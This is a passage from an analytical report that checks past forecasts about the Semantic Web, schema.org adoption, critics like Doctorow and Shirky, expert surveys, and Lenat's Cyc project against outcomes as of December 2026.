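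Gartner's 15% forecast cannot be judged for December 2026 because "more extensive" has no clear threshold. JSON-LD alone was on about 31% of websites in 2024, which would be enough if any labelled data counted. But the share is probably tiny if the data must come with rules that software can reason from.

### Where the technology caught on

Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that the large search companies launched in 2011, has come closest to putting the idea into practice on ordinary web pages. Website owners had a reason to add the labels, because Google could show a marked-up recipe or product more prominently in its results. For example, Primpeli reports that after Google opened a job search and told employers how to label their advertisements, the number of properties that at least 30% of job sites supplied rose from 4 to 7 within a year. By 2024, 63,000 websites were labelling job advertisements,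 about nine times as many as in 2017.

Website owners supply the structured data that search engine companies ask for and little else. In June 2026, Google released counts of how many websites use each schema.org term, and *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) invites other companies to add their own counts. PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* found that 3,779 terms in the data were each used by fewer than 1,000 domains.

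Knowledge graphs, databases of entities joined by named relations, succeeded mostly inside organisations. *Unrethinking the Semantic Web*, a 2026 paper by Hogan, Lassila and Hendler, lists examples at companies including Amazon and the property website Zillow, and on Samsung phones. The best-known public knowledge graph is Wikidata, which volunteers started filling in 2012. It describes more than 100 million entities, supplies facts to Wikipedia and links its entries to more than 10,000 outside catalogues.

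These successes are more centralised than the 2001 design. Google and Amazon each control their own graph, Wikidata's editors share one database, and a small group manages schema.org's vocabulary. Berners-Lee and colleagues thought central control was "stifling" and that a centralised system would quickly become unmanageable as it grew. Heylighen had made a similar mistake when he expected the central database of links to be a short-term solution. In both cases a single owner could settle what the terms meant and pay for the upkeep, which thousands of independent websites had little reason to do.

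Full ontologies have done best in biomedicine. Hogan and colleagues count hundreds that work together, covering diseases, drugs, genes and symptoms, and say they have helped in diagnosis and clinical trials. A biologist comparing gene studies in mice and people needs the laboratories to use the same terms, and research institutions can pay specialists to maintain those terms. But biologists published the Gene Ontology in 2000, a year before the article, so the forecast deserves only modest credit for anticipating this trend.

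### The proponents' own assessments

Five years after the article, Berners-Lee and two colleagues at the University of Southampton admitted in *The Semantic Web Revisited* (Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall, 2006) that the "simple idea" remained "largely unrealized". Programs that compared prices or bid in auctions were common, but people had built each by hand for one task. The three argued that agents could flourish only once standards were well established, and that the standards were progressing steadily. They saw scientists' use of ontologies as an early sign of success, because the original web had also spread from a community of physicists.

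By 2009 the main standards for triples, ontologies and queries existed, but agents did not flourish until more than a decade later, when language models could use pages written for people. MCP came after those models and spread because the models were already useful. Common standards evidently help agents, but they were neither sufficient nor as necessary as the 2006 article supposed. Its comparison with physics was half right. Ontologies became important in science but did not spread from there to the public as the web had.

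Hogan, Lassila and Hendler wrote their assessment for the 25th anniversary of the article, which Lassila and Hendler had co-written with Berners-Lee. The three say the goal is unchanged and "closer than ever", but the path to it "requires some rerouting". They concede that building agents purely from logic looks more optimistic than it once did. They also think it too optimistic to entrust healthcare decisions to agents that are purely neural networks, so they favour combining logic with neural networks.

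They think the agents of 2026 mostly automate simple tasks and do not really act independently, which is a less favorable view than the table above might suggest. Pete and Lucy would also need full control over their own data, agents that can deal with other people's agents, and agents that can verify and explain what they did. The last of these is a strength of the old design. A language model can write a plausible account of how it chose a clinic, but the account may not match what the software did, and no other program can check it as it could check a proof.

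Their explanation for the delay is less convincing. They write that the article appeared during an "AI winter", a period of low funding and interest, and that people largely ignored its agents. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, agree that histories of AI depict those years as a winter, but they also describe a boom in Semantic Web research between 2000 and 2010. Agents had received plenty of attention before that. The two quote a 1996 article whose author warned that a company that didn't invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later he or she conceded that expectations had been too high. Researchers had time, money and standards, but most websites still had no reason to publish what the agents needed.

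"The destination stands" cannot be wrong if it only means that such agents would be good to have. To make it a forecast, someone could recruit 200 pairs of relatives, with the two relatives in each pair using agents from different companies, and give each pair an errand like Lucy's, including the medical record, the insurance, two diaries and a change of mind halfway through. An errand would be complete if the clinic expected the patient and the insurer paid. The forecast would be correct if the agents completed 90% of the errands by the end of 2030. It would be wrong if relatives still had to phone the clinic, or if the errand worked only when both relatives used the same company's agent.

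The claim about the new route needs a different test, one that checks whether ontologies still help an agent that has a language model. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) sets up four simulated online shops and gives agents the same shopping tasks through different interfaces, including ordinary web pages, a search index built from them, and MCP. Researchers could adapt this design to clinics and insurers and add a version with RDF, an ontology and proofs that software can check. If agents using that version completed more errands or caught wrong insurance answers that the others missed, the case for combining logic with neural networks would be much stronger. If agents did just as well with ordinary pages and plain tool descriptions, Berners-Lee and colleagues would have correctly predicted that agents would run such errands, but not which technology they would use.

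## How the Semantic Web's critics and the experts surveyed did

Many people doubted the Semantic Web while its supporters were still writing the standards. It is easy to give these sceptics too much credit, because most ambitious projects fall short of their founders' hopes, and someone who expects all of them to fail will usually be right without knowing much about any of them. A sceptic's reasons are a better test of foresight, because they imply which part of the plan will fail and what people will do instead. The critics below gave no dates, so this report judges their claims only as of December 2026.

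### Doctorow's seven obstacles

Metadata is data that describes other data, such as the artist's name in a music file or the label that marks a number as a price. In *Metacrap*, Doctorow (2001), a novelist and blogger, called a world of exhaustive, reliable metadata a "meta-utopia" and listed seven obstacles he considered insurmountable. He did not mention the Semantic Web by name, but it needed this kind of metadata from millions of websites.

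| Part | Obstacle and example | What it implied | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | All seven together | The meta-utopia never arrives | Hit so far |
| Labour | People lie: spam with misleading subject lines | Sellers publish false metadata to win customers | Hit |
| Labour | People are lazy: music files with no title or artist | Most people add no metadata, however easy it is | Partial hit |
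| Labour | People are stupid: nine eBay listings for "Plam Pilots" | Metadata is full of mistakes, even where accuracy pays | Partial hit |
| Labour | People don't know themselves: families who logged better television than they watched | Records of behaviour beat people's own descriptions | Hit |
| Mechanism | Schemas aren't neutral: one maker of washing machines puts energy use first, another colour | Competitors do not easily agree on a vocabulary | Partial hit |
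| Mechanism | Metrics influence results: ratings that could not measure three-minute music videos | Whoever sets the measure shapes what people publish | Hit |
| Mechanism | There is more than one way to describe something: "smut" or "art" | No single vocabulary suits everyone | Hit |

Doctorow's least convincing argument was that people would be too lazy to label their data, however easy it became. He pointed out that they left their music files untitled even when they could add the titles with one click. He may have been right about people, but later music programs looked up titles automatically, and Drupal came to label web pages by default. Automation also prevents some mistakes, since a program that copies a price from a shop's database will not mistype it.

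He preferred metadata that people create without meaning to. People who link to a page are usually trying to help their readers, but Google could count those links to estimate how reputable the page was. He thought this far more reliable than descriptions people write in order to be found. Search engines and recommendation services have relied on this kind of metadata ever since. But Google was already succeeding this way in 2001, so for search, predicting that the trend would continue would have been just as accurate.

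### Shirky on syllogisms and shared worldviews

In *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview*, Shirky (2003) attacked the reasoning that software was supposed to do with all this data. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two statements. For example, if humans are mortal and Greeks are human, then Greeks are mortal. Shirky, who wrote about the social effects of the internet, called the Semantic Web a machine for creating syllogisms and thought people had almost no use for them.

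One of his examples was about himself. Suppose a program finds these two statements:

1. The creator of shirky.com lives in Brooklyn.
2. People who live in Brooklyn speak with a Brooklyn accent.

The program would conclude that he had a Brooklyn accent, which he did not. The statement about accents is a generalisation, but it has the same form as a rule without exceptions, so the program can't tell the difference. Checking it against other statements for context would not solve the problem, because those would need context too. The insurance rule that Lucy's agent might use has the same weakness.

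Shirky also thought the scheme needed too much coordination, because metadata reflects a view of the world. Soviet librarians made the classics of Marxism-Leninism the first category in their catalogue, while Melvil Dewey's system put all non-Christian religions in the last of its categories for religion. Nobody can neatly convert one catalogue into the other. Shirky concluded that a large group can agree on simple descriptions, but only a small group can agree on detailed ones.

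| Part | Claim | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The Semantic Web will not be very useful | Partial hit |
| Mechanism | Deduction from web data will rarely help anyone | Hit |
| Mechanism | Any attempt at a global ontology will fail | Partial hit |
| Mechanism | Biologists cannot get a universal standard for describing genes | Partial hit |
| Labour | People will add metadata a bit at a time, out of self-interest | Hit |

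The closest thing to a global ontology is schema.org, which more than 45 million web domains used in 2024, according to Dublin Core's *Schema.org*. It has spread so widely partly because its users need to agree on little. For example, a bakery can label its opening hours without accepting a particular theory of what a business is.

Shirky was partly right about genes, for a similar reason. He argued that biologists could not have one standard while they still disagreed about what a gene was. The Gene Ontology, which was already in use, let them share terms for what genes do without settling that question. But the two main catalogues of human genes, RefSeq and Ensembl, still differ over which stretches of DNA to include.

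His main example of metadata that spread without the Semantic Web was RSS autodiscovery, which lets software find a blog's news feed. It went from proposal to use within days. He wrote that such successes would be unharmed if the whole Semantic Web effort were shelved. That was true by 2003, but the project had contributed to his example, because the first version of RSS, in 1999, was built on RDF, the Semantic Web's data format.

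McDermott (2003), an AI researcher at Yale whose work Shirky's essay praised, partly agreed with the essay. He thought many Semantic Web supporters were too optimistic about deduction, but that deduction had more uses than Shirky allowed, such as converting data from one type to another. Brickley (2003), of the World Wide Web Consortium, objected that Shirky's description of the project focused too much on formal inference.

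Cardoso's survey of practitioners, three years later, partly supports both sides. Only 4.3% of respondents used no reasoning software, so inference was widely used. But 79% said a typical ontology in their organisation had 1,000 concepts or fewer, and Cardoso concluded that people could share and combine data with RDF alone. Brickley later worked at Google on schema.org, which uses very little inference.

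### Norvig's questions to Berners-Lee

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, raised more practical problems on 18 July 2006, after Berners-Lee's talk on the Semantic Web at an AI conference in Boston. Shi (2006) copied a news report of the exchange to a mailing list. Montfort (2006), who was in the audience, described it the same day in *Google's Norvig Questions Berners-Lee on the Semantic Web*.

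Norvig named incompetence, competition and deception as obstacles to the Semantic Web. He said Google dealt with millions of site owners who could not write ordinary web pages correctly, so they would struggle with anything harder. A market leader had little reason to adopt a standard that helped its rivals. People already tricked search engines into showing advertisements for Viagra, and this might become easier if software read the data with less human oversight.

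Berners-Lee answered that people were not supposed to write RDF by hand, because simple scripts could convert the databases they already had. Competition could also encourage companies to share data. Once one bookseller published its list of titles, others might publish prices and then stock levels. To guard against deception, software could record where each piece of data came from and decide which sources to trust.

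| Part | What Norvig's objection implied | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Most site owners will not produce good data by themselves | Hit |
| Labour | Market leaders will keep their data to themselves | Partial hit |
| Mechanism | Publishers of false data will need policing | Hit |

These are forecasts only in a loose sense. Norvig said he was not against the Semantic Web, and within a week the blog post *Berners-Lee vs. Norvig* (2006) complained that people were misreading him as saying it could not work. Crediting him with predicting its failure would repeat that misreading.

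Montfort also forecast that publishing data would never inspire as much enthusiasm as writing for people, because it is less fun. He noted that Berners-Lee had just urged everyone to contribute RDF, but that he, Montfort, was writing a blog post instead. The forecast was right, and it proved important because the text that people enjoyed writing became the training data for language models.

### Why markup spread anyway

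By October 2024 about 44% of websites had some markup, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Doctorow or Norvig. Search companies had given site owners a reason to add it, even though the owners had not become more diligent. Google's *Four years of Schema.org* describes benefits such as a film's rating beside its search result or a recipe in a row of cards with photographs.

Rewards alone might not have been enough, since eBay sellers misspelt "Palm Pilot" even though it lost them money. But most of the labelling was automatic, as Berners-Lee had told Norvig it would be. Most websites ran on structured databases even when they published only ordinary pages, according to *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web* by Guha, Brickley and Macbeth. A shop's database already recorded which number was the price, so its software only had to include that label in the page.

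The launch of schema.org also counts against the argument about washing machines, since rival search companies did agree on a vocabulary. They all wanted cheaper and more reliable data from other people's websites. Manufacturers did not have to agree with one another. Each could use the search companies' terms or do without the better display in search results.

The rewards also made lying more profitable. Some businesses published glowing reviews of themselves with markup that put gold stars beside their search results. In 2019 Google stopped showing stars for businesses that marked up reviews of themselves on their own sites. Berners-Lee had expected software to judge which sources to trust, but a few companies set and enforced the rules.

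### What people working on the Semantic Web expected

Cardoso collected his answers between 12 December 2006 and 26 January 2007, mostly through mailing lists for people interested in the subject. The estimate that mainstream adoption was "five to ten years away" was his own. On timing, the questionnaire asked only when respondents' own organisations would put ontology-based systems into production:

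| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Now | 25.4% |
| Within 6 months | 20.9% |
| Within 12 months | 13.7% |
| Within 18 or 24 months | 11.9% |
| No plans | 27.9% |

The answers can't be judged as forecasts without a follow-up survey showing how many of these systems went into use. Even if all of them did, that would be little evidence of adoption across the web, which depended on millions of site owners who did not read Semantic Web mailing lists. Even among the lists' readers, more than a quarter had no plans to use the technology.

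### The Pew and Elon survey of 2009–10

Three years later, a broader group gave its views in an online survey, reported in Anderson and Rainie's *The Fate of the Semantic Web* (2010). The Pew Research Center and Elon University ran the survey from 2 December 2009 to 11 January 2010. They gave respondents ten pairs of opposite statements about 2020 and asked them to choose the more likely one in each pair and explain why.

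Some of the 895 respondents had published predictions about the internet in the early 1990s. The organisers picked others for their positions in the industry, and many more came through email, Twitter or Facebook. Since people chose whether to take part, the percentages describe only those who answered. The last column below comes from subtracting the 371 regular participants from the total.

| Statement about the Semantic Web in 2020 | Regulars (371) | Everyone (895) | Others (524) |
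|---|---|---|---|
| Less effective than its creators hoped, and average users have not noticed much difference | 52% | 47% | about 43% |
| Achieved to a significant degree, and it has clearly made a difference to average users | 38% | 41% | about 43% |
| No answer | 10% | 12% | about 13% |

Anderson and Rainie saw no great difference between the regulars and the full sample. But the other respondents were evenly split, so the pessimists' whole lead came from the regulars.

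The pessimistic statement came closer to the truth. In 2020 no agent could run Lucy's errand, and few people outside the industry could have said what the Semantic Web was. The pessimistic statement was also the safer choice, because hardly any project is as effective as its creators hope.

Which statement proved right is still open to argument, because each combines a claim about the technology with a claim about users, and one can be true while the other is false. By 2020 search results routinely included recipe cards and film ratings that depended on markup, and users saw them without knowing where they came from. The investor Esther Dyson chose the optimistic statement but added that nobody would notice, which is part of the pessimistic one. Patrick Schmitz of the University of California, Berkeley, called his own answer "misleading".

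The term "Semantic Web" was also a problem. Elon University's *The 2010 Survey* (2010), a collection of anonymous answers, includes several from people who had never heard of it. One respondent voted yes but admitted lacking the expertise to say more. Alex Halavais, who studied search engines, predicted that by 2020 the promoters would "change their definitions and declare victory". By 2020 they had put more emphasis on linked data and knowledge graphs, but in 2026 Hogan, Lassila and Hendler still claimed only to be closer to the goal.

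Treating the share of pessimists among those who chose a statement as a probability gives a rough Brier score. If the pessimistic statement came true, the share among all respondents (47/88, or about 53%) scores 0.22, the regulars' 58% scores 0.18, and a coin toss scores 0.25. This is a loose use of the votes, since a divided group may consist of people who are each quite certain, but it suggests that the group as a whole did little better than a coin toss.

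### What the written answers got right

Anderson and Rainie warned that the written answers mattered more than the votes, and the written answers have held up much better. About half a dozen of the nearly 80 signed answers in their report expected AI or statistical methods to do what markup was meant to do. Others doubted that machines could deal with human meaning at all.

| Respondent | Expectation | 2020 | December 2026 |
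|---|---|---|---|
| Hal Eisen, Ask.com | AI achieves many of the Semantic Web's goals | Partial hit | Hit |
| César Córcoles, Universitat Oberta de Catalunya | Statistical methods supply the meaning, and most users benefit without noticing | Hit | Partial hit |
| Bernie Hogan, Oxford Internet Institute | Machine learning makes the difference, much of it using networks of friends | Partial hit | Partial hit |
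| Cameron Lewis, Arizona Department of Health Services | Software works out meaning from plain text, and coding by hand disappears | Partial hit | Partial hit |
| Chris DiBona, Google | Ontologies work in small communities but never across the whole web | Hit | Hit so far |
| Chris Dede, Harvard | No reason to expect a breakthrough in AI's hard problems within ten years | Miss | Miss |
| Critics as summarised in the report | Machines can never comprehend human meaning | Partial hit | Miss |

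Eisen was right that AI would succeed and that the Semantic Web made false assumptions about its inputs, but he did not say what kind of AI he meant. Córcoles was more specific, expecting meaning to come from "data mining and other statistical techniques". In 2019 Google began using a neural language model to interpret searches, and few users noticed the change. His forecast fits 2026 slightly less well, because people do notice chatbots.

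Bernie Hogan (not the Hogan of the 2026 assessment) compared two ways of recording friendships. A little over a million people used the Semantic Web's format, while half a billion were on social networks that let them click on "friend". He expected machine learning to use such simple data. It did, especially in choosing what people saw on social networks, but ordinary text proved a far richer source of meaning.

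Ismael Peña-López of the Open University of Catalonia came closest to identifying the reason for the later success. He suggested that more data and computing power might beat cleverer methods based on metadata. Norvig and two Google colleagues had published a similar argument in 2009, but few other respondents used it.

The doubters often started from the observation that human language is messy, as did the people who expected statistics to work. Mark Edwards of Harvard Divinity School wrote that meaning depends on context and on mental processes that people barely understand, and he expected the Semantic Web to disappoint as earlier AI had. An anonymous respondent argued that language takes infinitely many forms and that nobody can "program for infinity". The infinity argument is a good one against writing all the rules by hand, but not against a network that learns from examples.

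By the end of 2026, language models could read an ordinary web page, answer questions about it and act on the answer. The claim was therefore wrong if "comprehend" means using language correctly. If it means having an inner grasp of what words mean, as Searle would have insisted, the claim cannot be settled, but it was also not a forecast of what software could do for users. Most of the doubters who signed their responses were also more careful than the summary suggests. Jim Warren, a veteran technology activist, said only that he was "quite cynical" about how much meaning machines could extract.

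Dede reasoned that AI had made little progress on its hard problems in decades, so the next ten years would probably be no different. This "no change" baseline failed in less than three years, when the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft Research did not expect the Semantic Web even by 2030. He may still be right about Berners-Lee's design, but agents already do some of what it was meant to do.

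One anonymous respondent called the Semantic Web "an AI-complete problem", meaning that its markup would make little difference to ordinary users until researchers had solved much more of AI in general. This prediction fits what happened with agents better than most of the signed answers do.

These good answers are weak evidence of how well experts forecast in general. Only about half of the respondents explained their votes, and Elon University published only some of the anonymous explanations. Anyone reading them in 2026 also knows what happened and can pick out the ones that proved right.

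### The look-back that left the Semantic Web out

In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited the surveys and found that "many forecasts were on the mark". They examined eight predictions but did not say how they chose them. They listed the Semantic Web among past topics but did not score it.

The four surveys that asked about 2020 covered 33 scenarios or pairs of scenarios. The eight predictions draw on nine of these, because virtual and augmented reality came from separate surveys. If, say, 16 of the 33 came true, someone free to choose nine could report either a perfect record or a complete failure, with every verdict accurate.

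There is no sign that Vogels and colleagues hid failed predictions. They wrote that neither of two opposite statements about technology companies and governments had come true, and that virtual reality had not caught on as most respondents expected. Leaving out the Semantic Web did not make the experts look better either, since the more popular answer was roughly right. Vogels and colleagues may have left it out because it was too obscure for general readers or too hard to settle. But leaving out hard cases still distorts a record, because it makes clear successes and clear failures look more common than they are.

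Their choice of people to interview was more biased. Several were respondents whose forecasts had held up well, such as Stowe Boyd on governments and technology companies. Interviews like these can show how someone reached a good forecast, but not how many others reasoned the same way and were wrong. A similar selection effect favors Doctorow and Shirky, because people still quote their essays partly because the Semantic Web disappointed. A fairer test of the surveys would score all 33 items against criteria fixed before anyone looked up the results.

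## Forecasts that hand-coded knowledge would yield intelligence

The Semantic Web depended on millions of site owners describing their data for software, which they had little reason to do. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project avoided that problem by paying people to write down common sense, starting in 1984. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001) describes a staff of 65, about 20 of them philosophers, at Cycorp, the company in Austin, Texas, that had taken over the project in 1995. Cyc is an unusually good test of whether hand-coded knowledge yields intelligence because people did the work for four decades.

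### How Cyc reaches a conclusion

Cyc's basic unit is the assertion, a statement in a formal language based on predicate logic. Lenat explained the attraction of predicate logic in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Douglas Lenat*: "a mechanical procedure" can derive from a set of statements the same conclusions that a person would. The rule that you have to be awake to eat becomes

for all x and t: eats(x, t) → awake(x, t)

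where x is a person, t is a time and the arrow means "implies".

A general rule can replace many separate assertions. In 1995 Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. It would take 499,500 assertions (1,000 × 999 / 2) to state for each pair that people in one are rarely in the other, as with surgeons and masons. Lenat's staff instead entered a single rule that two professions are probably independent unless one is a specialisation of the other.

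Most common-sense rules have exceptions. At first the staff gave each assertion a number for its certainty, but they had no good way to tell whether the right figure was 0.999 or 0.9998, and dozens of people were making up numbers that had to be used together. The staff switched to treating most assertions as true by default and having the software compare the arguments for and against a conclusion. They also sorted assertions into contexts, each with its own assumptions. In Hiltzik's example, Dracula is a vampire in the context of fiction, although vampires do not exist in the context of the physical world.

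Suppose a user enters the fact that Maria and Tom were eating at the same table at eight o'clock, and asks whether Maria could see Tom's nose. With rules close to Lenat's own examples, the reasoning runs:

1. Maria was eating at eight (given).
2. Anyone who is eating is awake (rule).
3. Maria was awake at eight (from 1 and 2).
4. Maria and Tom were at the same table (given).
5. People who are awake can usually see the noses of others at their table (default rule, from a context that assumes adequate light and normal sight).
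6. Maria could see Tom's nose (from 3, 4 and 5).

If the user adds that a power cut had left the room in total darkness, the rule about noses no longer applies, because its context assumes adequate light. Another context supplies the assertion "You cannot see anything", and the software withdraws its conclusion about Tom's nose. It keeps the conclusion that Maria was awake, since people have to be awake to eat, even in the dark.

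The inference engine is the software that finds such chains. A six-step chain is easy to follow on paper, but the engine has to find the few relevant assertions among a million. Lenat's team gave up completeness, the guarantee of finding every conclusion that follows, in return for speed and a more expressive language. They eventually wrote more than a thousand specialised modules, each fast at one kind of problem. The most general module was so slow that they switched it off in 2010.

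Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, noticed the search problem early. On a visit, he was impressed when Cyc flagged inconsistencies between databases, but it struggled when he asked "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?" Pratt told Hiltzik that Cyc "didn't know what it knew". Hiltzik dates the visit to 1984, probably a mistake for 1994, the date of Pratt's own report. Cycorp's programmers later told Pratt they had fixed the flaw.

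### Why typing was supposed to lead to learning

Lenat had previously tried to build programs that learned without much prior knowledge. According to Hiltzik, his Automated Mathematician of the 1970s started with 78 concepts and 243 rules of thumb. It discovered division by looking for the inverse of multiplication, but eventually drifted into rudimentary arithmetic and stopped. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules of thumb. It won a tournament of imaginary space battles in 1981 and again in 1982, but it ran out of discoveries too. Lenat concluded that such programs stall because they know so little. His forecast for Cyc rested on four premises:

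1. Learning requires prior knowledge.
2. People leave most of that knowledge out of what they write, so a program cannot get it by reading.
3. The knowledge is finite, and a team can type in enough of it.
4. Beyond a critical mass, a program can read and converse, and so collect the rest by itself.

Lenat illustrated the need for prior knowledge with the first words of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*: "Good morning, Dr. Chandra, this is HAL. I'm ready for my first lesson." Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* reprints his analysis from a 2001 article by the journalist Clive Thompson. Lenat argued that a machine that could say this would be far past its first lesson, because it would already have to know what a morning is, that people greet one another, and that they address doctors by title and surname.

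The claim that this knowledge is unwritten is just as important, because there would have been much less reason to type in such facts if ordinary text had contained them. Lenat thought that even children's encyclopedias would not mention that you can't remember events that have not happened yet, and that saying so to someone would be confusing or insulting.

Estimates of how much knowledge had to be entered by hand were rough. In 1991 Lenat and the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum collected several that came to about a million concepts. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each and got 900,000. Marvin Minsky multiplied 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21 by four new concepts an hour and got 800,000. But 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours, including sleep, and at 16 waking hours a day Minsky's method gives about 490,000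 concepts. In 1995, when Lenat thought the critical mass was near, Cyc had about 100,000 concepts, well below all of these figures.

Lenat meant typing in knowledge by hand to be a temporary stage, "a 20-year detour to pull the mattress off the road" so that traffic could flow again.

### Lenat's dates

Lenat's first forecast, from around 1983, was cautious. Thompson reports that he expected the project to take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, with only a 10–20% chance of success. If the project failed, a forecast of 15%, the midpoint of that range, earns a Brier score of 0.15², or about 0.02, which is very good. Thompson's article appeared in 2001, so Lenat may have remembered his early doubts as greater than they were, but the 1995 paper also says that he and Mary Shepherd began "knowing we had little chance of success".

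His public statements became much more hopeful. In 1989 he and his colleague R. V. Guha looked forward to a time around 2000 when nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc. The table below lists his main dated expectations from 1995 onwards. A claim counts as a hit if anyone's software achieved it, by any method.

| Said in | What would exist, and by when | Stated date | December 2026 |
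|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Software that understands ordinary language and learns from it, by 2005 | Miss | Hit |
| 1995 | Word processors that check content, by about 2005 | Miss | Hit |
| 1995 | Software that fleshes out outlines into documents, early in the new century | Miss | Hit |
| 1997–98 | A generally intelligent machine, by 2020 or 2025, depending on the interview | Miss for 2020, partial hit for 2025 | Partial hit |
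| 2001–02 | A machine that knows as much as a typical person, by 2007 | Miss | Hit |
| 2001 | A machine that has read everything and learns more from its own experiments, by about 2011 | Miss | Partial hit |

Lenat gets generous treatment in the first row, since he wrote only that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high". His two forecasts about word processors deserve more credit because they were specific. He imagined software that would notice when an author had written "Later, we will address..." and never returned to the subject, and that would expand an outline into sentences and paragraphs. Language models do both on request.

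Cyc brought about none of these things, so every forecast in the table was wrong about the mechanism. The forecast with the latest dates came closest to being true by its deadline, mainly because it left time for another method to arrive. In 2005 Lenat said it could easily take another two decades before a much larger Cyc underlay countless software applications. Twenty years later, countless applications did rely on a few large general-purpose systems, but these were language models.

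In 2001 and 2002, Lenat also predicted that the public would help build Cyc. He expected internet users to enter 10 million assertions in 2002 alone, and Cyc to hold 100 million by 2007. Cycorp released a small part of Cyc as OpenCyc to attract these volunteers, but they never contributed nearly that much, and the company stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017. Wikipedia, which started in 2001, did attract huge numbers of volunteers, who wrote ordinary prose for people to read.

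A Stanford Magazine article from about 2002 reports Lenat's view that computers would become smarter by being given common sense, without faster chips or bigger memories. Language models needed both of those hardware improvements to acquire common sense.

### What the work cost and what it produced

Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc, whose abstract *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes, puts the project at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is nearly $7 per assertion. Earlier figures from Lenat and Hiltzik make it possible to check whether the work became easier as Cyc grew:

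| Year | Assertions | Person-years so far | Assertions per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 million | About 100 | 10,000 |
| 2001 | 1.4 million | About 500 | 2,800 |
| 2025 | About 30 million | About 2,000 | 15,000 |

These ratios are crude. Lenat called the number of assertions a "red herring", because one good rule can replace thousands of narrow ones, and his staff probably did not count them consistently. But if Cyc had begun to collect knowledge by itself, output per person should have risen enormously. After 2001 the staff added about 19,000 assertions per person-year, less than twice the 1995 average.

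Cyc's cost alone does not explain its failure or make the project look especially wasteful. OpenAI's chief executive has said that training GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, cost more than $100 million.

Cyc did have practical uses. Hiltzik reports that in July 1998 the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other systems 300 pages of difficult material and asked them strategic questions. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored better than all the others combined. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a Wired profile of Lenat, reports that Cyc had 15 million rules and that Goldman Sachs had used it to monitor the bank's technology. Lenat said Cyc was ready for the real world.

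In the same month, he spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). The article's main example is the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a heart operation. The software was supposed to find suitable patients for a study and explain each choice with a chain of reasoning. Such a tool is useful, but the staff had to add medical knowledge to Cyc for this, as the builders of expert systems had always done.

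Outsiders found it hard to judge how much common sense Cyc had. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to the use of logic in AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation. Cyc's failure to learn independently is clearer. Lenat forecast that if people typed in about a million axioms, the system would begin to read and learn. They typed in thirty times as many, and it still did not read and learn on its own, so the forecast was wrong. A defender could say that the real threshold is higher still, but would need to give a new figure.

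### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed on a blog about Cyc. The project was still adding knowledge, and nobody had yet built a large language model. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible. He took it to mean that researchers overrate architecture (the design of an AI system) and that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He thought Cyc's knowledge base had a "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration", but that it contained only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

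Yudkowsky called almost everything in Cyc "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing every English name in an AI system with a random string and seeing what the system could still do. IBM's chess program Deep Blue would play just as well. He thought Cyc might still count or check the consistency of simple axioms, but a reader would no longer be tempted to think that it knew anything about Paris or France. He also listed abilities Cyc lacked, including probabilistic reasoning, sensing and acting.

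Hanson replied that the test was unfair, because a person whose every word was replaced by a random string could not hold a conversation either. This is a good objection, because software for language models also converts words, or parts of words, into arbitrary numbers before training. The numbers start out meaningless, and the model learns from how they occur together in an enormous amount of text. Cyc had far less for a program to work with, about ten assertions per concept in 1995. Yudkowsky was right that labels with so few assertions about them do not amount to much knowledge, but language models acquired a great deal of knowledge from words alone, before they could sense or act.

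Hanson's one testable forecast was that if knowledge mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat believed, there would be "serious AI attempts to import Cyc's knowledge", because no other source came close to it. Knowledge did matter, but the forecast was wrong because the leading AI companies built their models on web text and books. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was hopeless as a route to general AI, though the probabilistic models he favoured at the time did not lead there either.

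Hanson's last suggestion was closer to what happened. He thought the most promising modest skill for researchers to work on first could be answering questions from an encyclopedia, though it could equally be something else. This is too hedged to score, but language models did become good at answering questions before developers turned them into agents.

### How much people built by hand in Wolfram Alpha and Watson

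Two systems released within three years of that exchange combined hand-built knowledge with other methods. Wolfram Alpha, which Stephen Wolfram's company launched in May 2009, answers questions by calculation. Staff check and organise data and write formulas for particular subjects. If someone asks how far away the Moon is tonight, the program interprets the question, selects a formula for the Moon's orbit and calculates the distance. The company said at launch that the system had more than 10 trillion pieces of data and 50,000 kinds of algorithms and models. People produced nearly all of this, though much of the data came from existing databases.

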